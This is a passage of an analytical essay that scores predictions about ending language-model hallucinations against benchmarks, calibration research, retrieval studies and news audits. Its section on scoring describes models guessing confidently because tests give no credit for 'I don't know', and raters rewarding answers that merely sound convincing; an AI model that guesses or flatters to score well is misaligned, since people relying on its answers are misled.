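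In October, Artificial Analysis changed the test. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones, and fixes some that were ambiguous or mistaken (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It has 3,000 questions, half as many as before (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Most models score lower on version 1.1, so a drop from the earlier version does not mean that a model got worse.

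Google's newest models did well on this version, and they did it by declining to answer. Around the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two numbers are enough to work out the others. If *c* is the share of questions it got right and *i* the share it got wrong, then

*c* − *i* = 0.54 and *i* = 0.11 × (1 − *c*),

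which gives *c* ≈ 0.59 and *i* ≈ 0.05. It was wrong on about 5% of all questions and about 7% of those it attempted. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore below 20% on all three measures, and it still answered well over half of a set of very hard questions correctly. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had given a wrong answer to 41% of the original set.

This restraint also means fewer right answers. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the same questions right and 22% wrong, which is about nine more right answers per hundred than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That surely includes a doctor or a lawyer, but perhaps not someone collecting ideas to check later.

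A low hallucination rate alone is not impressive. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost certainly knew little, had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new version, 4%, but its overall score was outside the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is the best example of how much the denominator matters. Its hallucination rate was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. If that ranking includes Fable 5.1, Astra got at least 68% right, so it was wrong on at most about 19% of all questions. Suleyman could correctly say that, at 19%, OpenAI's best model had reached his threshold, and Marcus could correctly reply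 that when the model did not have the right answer, it made one up more often than not.

### Scoring the prediction

"By 2025" strictly means by the start of 2025, but many people use it to mean by the end of that year. AA-Omniscience did not exist at the start of 2025, so the nearest substitute is SimpleQA. OpenAI's newest model at the time, o1, answered 44% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, but only 16% of PersonQA questions.

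| Reading of "largely eliminated" | Deadline 1 January 2025 | Deadline 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations are rare in all the leading models | Missed | Missed |
| AA-Omniscience: error rate of 20% or less | Met late | Met late |
| AA-Omniscience: 20% or less of attempted answers wrong | Met late | Met late |
| AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate of 20% or less | Met late | Met late |
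| Ordinary ChatGPT use: major errors in 20% or less of answers | Met late | Met |

The first row uses the everyday sense of Suleyman's words, without the 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.1 still answer wrongly in most cases where they lack the right answer, so hallucinations have not been "largely eliminated" from them in that sense. The "met late" verdicts on AA-Omniscience are based on Gemini 4 Carbon, which reached the threshold on every measure about ten months after the later deadline. If all the leading models had to pass, those rows would be marked as missed too.

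The bottom row depends on OpenAI's own test. GPT-4o was just above the threshold, and both versions of GPT-5 were well below it in August 2025. If the test counted false claims instead of faulty answers, GPT-4o would also be below the threshold.

Judged by the later deadline, the prediction was partly met. It came true for everyday questions with search switched on but failed for expert questions without search. This verdict depends heavily on the 20% figure that Marcus reported. Without it, we would have only Suleyman's original post to judge by, and the prediction would count as missed.

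### The Manifold market

Marcus and Yudkowsky wanted to bet on this, and so did users of Manifold, a website where people wager play money on questions that other users set and judge. One market was titled *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* Its creator took the question from the Associated Press article in which Emily Bender said "This isn't fixable". An early trade moved the market's probability of a yes from 33% to 31%. The probability was 5% on 8 June 2025, with 687 traders, and 8% on 3 November, with 708.

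"Fixed" is a much tougher standard than "largely eliminated", at least on Suleyman's reported definition, so the market's low price is not direct evidence against his prediction. The standard was also unclear. The market's creator said the answer would be no if they could copy someone's prompt and get a hallucination, but also that a reputable report of a 95% reduction in hallucinations would be enough for a yes. Those rules conflict, because a model that hallucinates 95% less often would still hallucinate on some prompts. Another user asked whether the 95% was relative to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the previous model.

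Under the copied-prompt rule, the answer at the end of 2025 was plainly no. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best-scoring model when AA-Omniscience came out, had answered nearly 1,900 of the test's questions wrong, and 600 of the test's questions were public for anyone to copy. The 95% rule would also have been hard to satisfy. The drop from Gemini 3 Pro's 41% to Gemini 4 Carbon's 5% came too late and on a different set of questions, and even that is a reduction of only about 89%.

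The traders also disagreed about what a fix would look like. One preferred a system that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise admits that it doesn't know, over a system that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. On AA-Omniscience, the first system would score 79.9 and the second 98. The trader's preference makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least about 21 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Another trader also wanted fewer errors but thought 80% was too low to be useful.

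A play-money price is weak evidence about any of this. It reflects what several hundred interested people expected one person to decide, and they risked no real money. Prices near zero are also likely to be a little too high. At 8%, a trader who was certain the answer would be no had to tie up 92 units of play money until January to gain 8, and many would find a better use for them. For the same reason, the rise from 5% to 8% is weak evidence that people had become more hopeful after GPT-5, and only 21 more traders had joined in between.

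## Raza Habib, 2024: better training within a year

Altman and Suleyman said little about how hallucinations would go away, but Raza Habib gave a reason along with his date. He ran Humanloop, a London start-up that worked on making language model training more efficient, and on 16 April 2024 he joined a panel at a Fortune conference in the city. Royle reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024) that Habib was optimistic about solving the problem and, when pressed for how long it would take, answered, "Within a year."

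Habib based his prediction on how developers train models. They first pretrain a model to predict the next word, then fine-tune it, usually on examples of good answers. Last, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Habib said that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers train them on human preferences, so their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. Preference training then undoes this. "So the knowledge is kind of there already," he said, and developers only had to work out how to preserve it.

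Habib thought the models could be useful even if no one solved hallucination. He said people were used to imperfect tools, such as a search engine that returns a list of links instead of an answer. He also wanted models to act as "conjecture machines" that propose strange new ideas for people to filter.

The headline's "solvable" is weaker than "solved", but Habib was answering a question about how long solving it would take. The one-year period he gave ended on 16 April 2025.

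### Calibration before and after

The best-known evidence for Habib's premise came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in 2023, a year before he spoke. The report includes two plots of GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave each option, A to D, grouped the options by that probability, and checked how many in each group were correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated. After post-training, which covers everything developers do after pretraining, its calibration was significantly worse.

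However, the same report shows that post-training made GPT-4 much better at TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Post-training had therefore made the model more truthful as well as less calibrated, which complicates Habib's argument because he treated the loss of calibration as the thing to fix.

Some of the damage may be easy to repair. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but that adjusting a single number, the "temperature", largely corrected this on several tests. A model gives each option a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers divided all the scores by 2.5 before this conversion, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, a confidence of 99% becomes about 86%. The model still prefers the same option,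 so its accuracy doesn't change. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do harm that no such adjustment could undo.

### Schulman on how models learn to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had blamed a different stage of training in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder's summary, he said the problem starts when developers fine-tune a model on example answers. Suppose an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to recall what it has learned, but otherwise it trains the model to make up an answer, even though the example is correct. The person who wrote the example usually can't tell which facts the model has already learned. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when developers train a small model on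 a larger model's answers, because the larger model has learned more facts.

Schulman thought that models could judge, at least for simple questions, whether they knew the answer. Developers could therefore add training examples in which the model expresses doubt, challenges a false premise or admits a mistake. These would teach the model how to express doubt but not when, so he proposed also using reinforcement learning, where the reward can depend on whether that particular model was right.

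He also explained why OpenAI's reinforcement learning had not yet made its models reliable. OpenAI trained its reward system on people's rankings of pairs of answers, which show which answer is better but not by how much. A long answer may be right except for one mistake in a hundred lines of code. The people ranking the answers may also lack the information to check a claim, and they tend to approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right".

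Habib and Schulman therefore disagreed about reinforcement learning. Habib thought that preference training destroyed something useful, while Schulman hoped a better form of reinforcement learning would teach models to use it. The evidence is mixed on which training stage harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) supports Schulman. In its experiments, fine-tuning on instructions and answers significantly harmed calibration, longer fine-tuning harmed it more, and RLHF afterwards made little difference. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to Habib's view. It covers four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by commercial standards, and treats preference training as the source of the problem. In its published plots, calibration is worst right after preference training, and each of three repairs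 improves it. Both stages may well do some harm, with the share from each depending on the developer's methods.

Researchers have since tried something very close to Habib's idea. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the pretrained model to correct the confidence of the finished one, without retraining either. It also warns that better confidence figures may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

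By September 2026 the problem Habib described had not gone away. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration until developers start measuring it. Its evidence for the damage is still the GPT-4 report, which is weak support for a claim about 2026 models. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, so the argument may be too pessimistic.

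### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, even a perfectly calibrated model has to hallucinate, even if everything in its training text is true.

Suppose the text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, four give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two different people. The Good–Turing method, which goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, estimates the probability that an eleventh statement would be about somebody new. The estimate is the share of statements about people mentioned exactly once, here two in ten. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well on large collections.

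A pretrained model learns to imitate its training text, so if it is well calibrated, about 20% of the birthdays it writes will belong to people it has never read about. Nothing in the text reveals those dates, so almost all of that 20% will be false. The general result, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

hallucination rate ≥ *m* − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

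where *n* is the number of training statements and *m* is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else. The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's statements that are false.

If 20% of 100 million statements about who ate what for lunch, where and why, appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model would make up at least 19.9% of its statements about lunches. The third term is practically zero because the number of possible false statements of this kind is enormous, and the last term is 0.07%. The formula is useless for birthdays, because there are only 364 false dates for each true one and the third term alone comes to 82%. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues has a sharper version for such cases, which gives a minimum of about 18% with the same 20% and 100 million statements.

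Kalai and Vempala point out that this result gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent books and articles, which the training text usually mentions several times. They also say hallucination is not inevitable, since their formula subtracts miscalibration. A model can hallucinate less than the minimum if it is badly calibrated in their sense, for example by refusing to give any birthday it has seen fewer than twice. They describe post-training as doing something like this, reducing hallucination but worsening calibration.

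Habib wanted to preserve calibration in a different sense from Kalai and Vempala's. They mean that the model produces each kind of statement about as often as real text does. Habib meant that the model's confidence in an answer matches the answer's chance of being right. A model can lose calibration in their sense and keep it in Habib's if it uses its confidence to decide when not to answer. Habib's plan therefore also needed a way to get the model to act on its confidence.

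Kalai and colleagues also extended the theory to other errors by comparing writing with sorting. In the sorting task, the model is given a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. A statement counts as sorted "true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that, with some small corrections, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate when it sorts. If no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with birthdays, the model will sort about half of them wrongly, and nearly everything it writes on the subject will be false.

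Better models do avoid some errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly found one. But reasoning can't reveal a birthday that was never published, so the only good answer to a question about one is "I don't know".

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues think models rarely give this answer because most tests penalize it. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a helpful answer with factual errors. When a test gives no credit for abstaining, a guess can only help. A model that guesses a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that abstains has none.

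The remedy is to take marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is more than zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than this sure |
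|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Most tests use the first row, and AA-Omniscience uses the second. The right penalty varies, because a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess freely in an exam and be careful elsewhere.

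The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that scoreboards are the main reason models guess. To show that, someone would have to train the same model under both scoring systems and compare the results, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a test with penalties by declining to answer, which fits their explanation, but this is only one case, and Google may have had other reasons.

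### What abstention costs

Habib's idea would be of little use if a model had to refuse most questions to avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues measured this tradeoff between refusals and errors on SimpleQA in February 2026. They had each of four leading models answer every question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. Otherwise, the model abstained. The table gives their results, with error rates calculated from their published scores.

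| Model | Right, normally | Right, with check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for each right answer it removed. That is a good trade for most purposes, although the check takes three steps instead of one. But all four models would score lower if only right answers counted.

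This experiment added a check to models that were already trained. The best evidence for the effect of training comes from GPT-5-mini, which belongs to the family that OpenAI trained partly to hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA twice, first in the ordinary way and then with an instruction to make its best guess.

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
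| Ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per hundred questions. The model would have been right on only about one in eleven of the questions it normally declined. Declining them was therefore mostly the right choice, which is good evidence for Habib's claim that the knowledge is "kind of there already".

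Other researchers have used a model's own confidence as the training signal. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that needs no human labels, because the reward is based on how much more probability the model gives to the words it chose than to the alternatives. On arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions, this improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and models that started out badly calibrated improved on both. The experiments required the models to answer every question, so they don't measure what is lost when a model abstains.

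Leading models still used their confidence poorly ten months after Habib's deadline. Kalai and colleagues told the four models in the first table how abstentions would be scored, which made answering worthwhile only when a model was more than 75% sure. Without the consistency check, fewer than three quarters of the answers each model chose to give were right, so all four scored worse than if they had refused every question. The same happened when the threshold was 90%.

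Habib's prediction did not come true. OpenAI released o3 on the day his year ended, and it made twice as many errors about people as its predecessor. He was partly right if he is read as predicting only that researchers would find a way to preserve calibration, since they had found partial ways, at least for small models and simple tests. But Habib was talking about solving hallucination, and calibration alone would not have done that. Kalai and colleagues show this with the extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly and gives its confidence as 0% each time, which makes it perfectly calibrated.

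### "This isn't fixable"

Emily Bender made the opposite prediction in the summer of 2023, and mathematicians soon seemed to have proved her right. In 2024 Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli showed that any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training. Banerjee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the first result, and even strengthen it, but deny that it matters in practice. Suzuki, in lecture slides with the same title, sets out the proof in steps:

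1. List every possible question. Each is a finite string of characters, so they can all go in one numbered list.
2. List every possible language model in the same way. Each is a computer program, which is also a finite string.
3. Invent a standard of truth. For question 1, rule out whatever model 1 answers. For question 2, rule out the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. There are infinitely many possible answers, so some always remain acceptable.
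4. Model 5 is now wrong on question 5 and every question after it. The same goes for every other model from its own number onwards.

The proof is valid, but the "truth" in step 3 is constructed solely to make the models wrong, and real facts need not behave like that. The list in step 2 also includes a program that always replies "I don't know". From that program's number onwards, this reply must count as a hallucination for the proof to work, though it isn't one in the ordinary sense. Kalai and colleagues give a slightly more useful counterexample, a program with a database of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can do far less than ChatGPT.

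Suzuki and colleagues add that infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that failed only on questions more than a million characters long would fail on infinitely many, but hardly anyone would notice. They prove that enough correct training data and a suitable method can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are.

That theorem assumes no pattern in the truth, so a model can't rely on working out an answer from similar questions. To be "enough", the training data would have to include nearly every question that people go on to ask. That could easily be more text than anyone will ever write, and the data would lack precisely the facts that appear once or never. So the theorem counters the impossibility proof, but it gives little reason to expect a fix.

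Two other theoretical studies, which Kalai and colleagues summarise, support Bender better. They show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that abstains does the second, so whether abstention counts as a fix depends on how many valid answers people are willing to lose.

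Bender did not define "fixable", just as Habib did not define "solve", so the same standard should apply to both. A reasonable one is a general-purpose assistant that answers most questions and is wrong so rarely that people don't need to check it. No such assistant existed in April 2025 or at the end of 2026, when even Gemini 4 Carbon got about 7% of the hard questions it attempted wrong. In September 2025, OpenAI denied that hallucinations were inevitable but still called them "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". Bender's prediction has held so far, but it remains unsettled because it has no end date and the fall in errors between Gemini 3 Pro and Carbon is evidence against it.

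## Jensen Huang, 2024 to 2026: look up the answer

Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had interviewed Sutskever a year earlier, wanted models to look things up, whereas Habib wanted developers to preserve what a model had learned in training. At Nvidia's annual developer conference in March 2024, Huang told reporters that hallucinations were solvable by adding a rule that the model must research every question before answering. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024) quotes him as saying that the AI "shouldn't just answer; it should do research first".

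In the second part of the rule, as Maruccia describes it in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence will…*, the model would compare what it found with established facts, discard any answer that proved misleading or baseless, and move on to the next one. According to Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable*, Huang also wanted AI to admit when it did not know. He set no date for any of this.

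### From "several years away" to "no longer hallucinating"

Eight months later Huang sounded less confident. On 23 November 2024 he received an honorary doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and spoke on stage with Harry Shum, the computer scientist who chairs its council (HKUST, *From Quips to Chips*, 2024). Shum said AI's demand for computing was growing fourfold every year, or about a millionfold in ten years, and asked whether the next decade would bring another millionfold increase.

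Huang answered indirectly, describing three stages in which AI uses computing power: pretraining, post-training, and the "thinking" that reasoning models do before they answer. He said users still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated, and that AI had to improve until "the answer that you get, you largely trust", in the version quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. He thought this was "several years away", and that in the meantime "we have to keep increasing our computation".

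Just over 14 months later, on 6 February 2026, he told CNBC, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." He had come to defend how much Nvidia's customers were spending, which worried investors. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were planning capital spending that could reach $660 billion in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026) quotes a milder remark from the same interview, that AI "has become useful and very capable".

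The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* called the claim false but suggested that Huang may have misspoken and meant that AI hallucinates "significantly less", or so rarely that people hardly notice. Some of his other remarks support this reading. In August 2025 he told investors that "the amount of hallucination has dropped significantly" because AI could now do research, plan and use tools, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). In No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026), a podcast released a month before the CNBC interview, he praised connecting models to search and using routers that send a model to do more research depending on how confident it is. He also said the industry had "addressed" hallucination, which can mean either working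 on a problem or solving it.

His next big speech fits the charitable reading less well. In March 2026, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), he said that OpenAI's o1 "made generative AI trustworthy and grounded on truth". But o1 works by the "thinking" he had described in Hong Kong, and OpenAI released the full version the month after he spoke there. So he already knew about the method when he said that trustworthy answers were several years away.

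### What Nvidia had to gain

Nvidia earns most of its money from the computers that run AI. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, $51.2 billion of its $57.0 billion in revenue came from data centres (Nvidia, 2025). In August 2025, Huang told investors that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia gets about $35 billion. He also said that a model that reasons and does research can need 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as one that answers straight away. Later in the month of the CNBC interview, Gerut (2026) reported in *What AI bubble?* that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $68 billion. Nvidia had also invested $10 billion in Anthropic.

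All three of Huang's statements suited Nvidia's chip business, although they don't agree with one another. Looking up every answer takes more computation. If trustworthy answers are still years away, the industry has to keep buying chips to get there. An end to hallucination would justify the money already spent on them. His financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't help much in working out which one was wrong.

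Gary Marcus raised the same issue in September 2026, when Huang declared that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas) had arrived. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Fortune (2026) counted this as Huang's third such declaration. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. At the March 2024 conference, Huang had expected artificial general intelligence within five years.

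### How a model looks something up

Huang's rule calls for retrieval before every answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a fairly typical retrieval system to check other models' claims against the web. For each claim, their system works as follows:

1. A language model writes a search query and gets five results.
2. If the results look too thin, it writes a better query and searches again, up to five times in all.
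3. The system opens the most promising results, usually no more than two web pages and one PDF per search.
4. It cuts the text into blocks and keeps the ones closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
5. A language model reads these blocks and decides whether they support the claim.

A chatbot with search follows much the same steps, except that it starts from a question and ends by writing an answer. To compare meanings in step 4, the system turns each block into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and blocks about similar things get similar numbers. The model writes the answer by ordinary next-word prediction. Having the right page in its input makes the right words much more likely, but the model can still write something that isn't on the page.

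There are four main ways for this to go wrong.

- The search finds the wrong document, or one that is out of date. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study of legal research tools, give an example from Lexis+ AI. It applied the "undue burden" test to an abortion law, although the US Supreme Court had overturned the decision behind that test in 2022.
- The model misreads the right document. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, the OpenAI test, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cites the correct paper, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.
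- The model adds something the document doesn't contain. This is a particular risk when it has found only the summary of a scientific paper and can't open the PDF, but the user wants details.
- The source itself is false. Crovitz describes a 2023 story on a website called Global Village Space about the suicide of the Israeli prime minister's psychiatrist. The site had apparently used AI to rewrite a satirical article from 2010. The psychiatrist never existed, but Iranian state broadcasters repeated the story, and a chatbot could summarise it perfectly and still be wrong.

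Even if a system avoided each of these four problems 95% of the time, and the problems occurred independently, it would avoid all four only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. The 95% is invented, but the example shows why a rule that sounds like a complete solution can leave many errors.

Researchers disagree about which of the four count as hallucinations. Fan and colleagues count only claims that the cited source doesn't support. By that definition, repeating the story about the psychiatrist with a link to Global Village Space wouldn't be a hallucination, though an auditor of news answers would count it as a serious error.

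### Crovitz's forecast and the news audits

Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* and co-chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, thought the fourth problem was the main one. He predicted that 2024 would be the year when AI models "begin to stop confabulating", because AI companies wanted to sell to businesses and governments, which insist on trustworthy information, and because a remedy was available. Microsoft had licensed NewsGuard's ratings and catalogue of false claims for its chatbot, Copilot, which then often cited good sources and identified some false claims as false.

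So Crovitz was recommending his own company's product. He was also open about how poorly chatbots handled false claims. When NewsGuard tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard with a sample of well-known falsehoods in 2023, the chatbots spread them between 80% and 98% of the time.

NewsGuard then began regular audits of ten leading chatbots. The auditors take ten false claims that are circulating in the news and put each one to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. They count an error when the chatbot repeats the claim as fact. The audits of August 2024 and August 2025 gave these results (the last row is calculated from the others):

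| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard attributed the change to web search. In 2024 many chatbots declined to discuss recent news because they had no information about it. A year later they could look it up, so they always answered, but some of what they found came from propaganda sites. Per hundred responses, refusals fell from 31 to 0, while corrections rose by 14 and repetitions of the false claim rose by 17. Search alone therefore helped little with contested news, which supports Crovitz's view that the choice of sources matters.

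A third of the prompts come from someone trying to spread the claim, so an ordinary reader would see false claims less often than 35% of the time. NewsGuard also changed the chatbots, the claims and the style of prompt between 2023 and 2024, so the fall from at least 80% to 18% doesn't by itself show that Crovitz's forecast was right.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a broader audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and graded more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure covers much more than hallucination, since answers could also fail for poor sourcing, presenting opinion as fact or leaving out context. Sourcing problems were serious in 31%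 of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including made-up details and outdated information.

The 20% figure is the one to compare with other tests, and it is very close to OpenAI's own result, in which GPT-4o with browsing on made a major error in 20.6% of answers. The questions and graders were different, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that OpenAI did not understate its older model's error rate.

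Crovitz's forecast is too vague to score because he gave no figure, and almost any improvement during 2024 would count as beginning to stop. If the models did improve that year, NewsGuard's next audit makes it hard to argue that the improvement continued.

### When every source is trustworthy

Legal databases offer a better test of Crovitz's remedy, because they contain real statutes and court decisions and no propaganda. Magesh and colleagues wrote just over 200 legal questions and used them to test research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two biggest legal publishers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claims. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% without a legal database.

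Retrieval from trustworthy sources reduced errors, by more than half in the better products, but one answer in six was still wrong or wrongly sourced. Some questions contained a false premise to test whether the tool would notice, which made the test harder than ordinary research. The researchers first released their results in 2024, a couple of months after Huang proposed his rule, and these products were already following the first half of it.

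Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a test that also removes the search step. It gives a model one document, asks for a summary based only on it, and has another model check whether the document supports everything in the summary. A true statement counts as an error if it isn't in the document. By 2025, the best models had error rates below 1% on Vectara's original set of about 1,000 mostly short texts. That November, the company switched to more than 7,700 longer and harder documents from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Several leading reasoning models had error rates above 10% on the new set.

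Models rarely misread or add things when summarising a page or so, but they do so quite often with a long report. Someone who had read only the old leaderboard could therefore reasonably have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues published the most demanding of these tests in February 2026, the month of the CNBC interview. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. The model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims. A second model generates the user's two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

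In law, research and medicine, the checking system described earlier picks out up to five claims per answer and tests each one. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist, has the wrong details, or doesn't support the claim. The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, it is the share of answers that install, import or use software that doesn't exist.

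They tested two models with and without web search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus did slightly worse on programming, by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

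On research questions, search cut the share of claims that failed because of the reference itself from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Models with search rarely invent a source. But even with search, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's. This kind of error is arguably more dangerous, because a user who clicks on the link will find a real paper on the right subject and has to read it to discover the mistake.

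Models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from their first answer later in the conversation. The error rate rose with each turn in law, research and medicine, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes. It fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, they tested when models admit ignorance. A model was quite likely to decline to answer about an invented painting or paper, but more likely to make something up about a real, obscure one. The researchers suspect that the training data contains just enough about obscure works to lead the model to guess. If so, a model is least likely to admit ignorance on the subjects where it most needs to look things up.

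These rates are far too high to apply to everyday use, because Fan and colleagues chose subjects where details are hard to find. Half of the research questions come from papers with no more than 30 citations. Their checker is also imperfect. Two postgraduate students judged about 120 claims by hand, and the checker's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched theirs 87.9% of the time. The students agreed with each other only 92.5% of the time. An average of 30% could therefore be off by several points, but hardly by enough to bring it near zero.

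### Scoring Huang's statements

Huang's March 2024 statement was partly right. For short questions with a definite answer, looking up the answer nearly solves the problem. GPT-5's thinking model answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and Fan and colleagues report 95.1% with web search, which is close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions. For longer answers in law, medicine and research, looking up information was not enough, even with good sources.

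Huang could object that nobody had tried his whole rule, since the products in these tests fetched documents but may not have checked their answers against them. The checker that Fan and colleagues built does something close to that checking, for about one cent per answer in search fees. Developers could have a model run every draft through it, which would catch many errors. But the checker disagrees with people on one claim in eight, so it would also miss some errors and reject some good answers.

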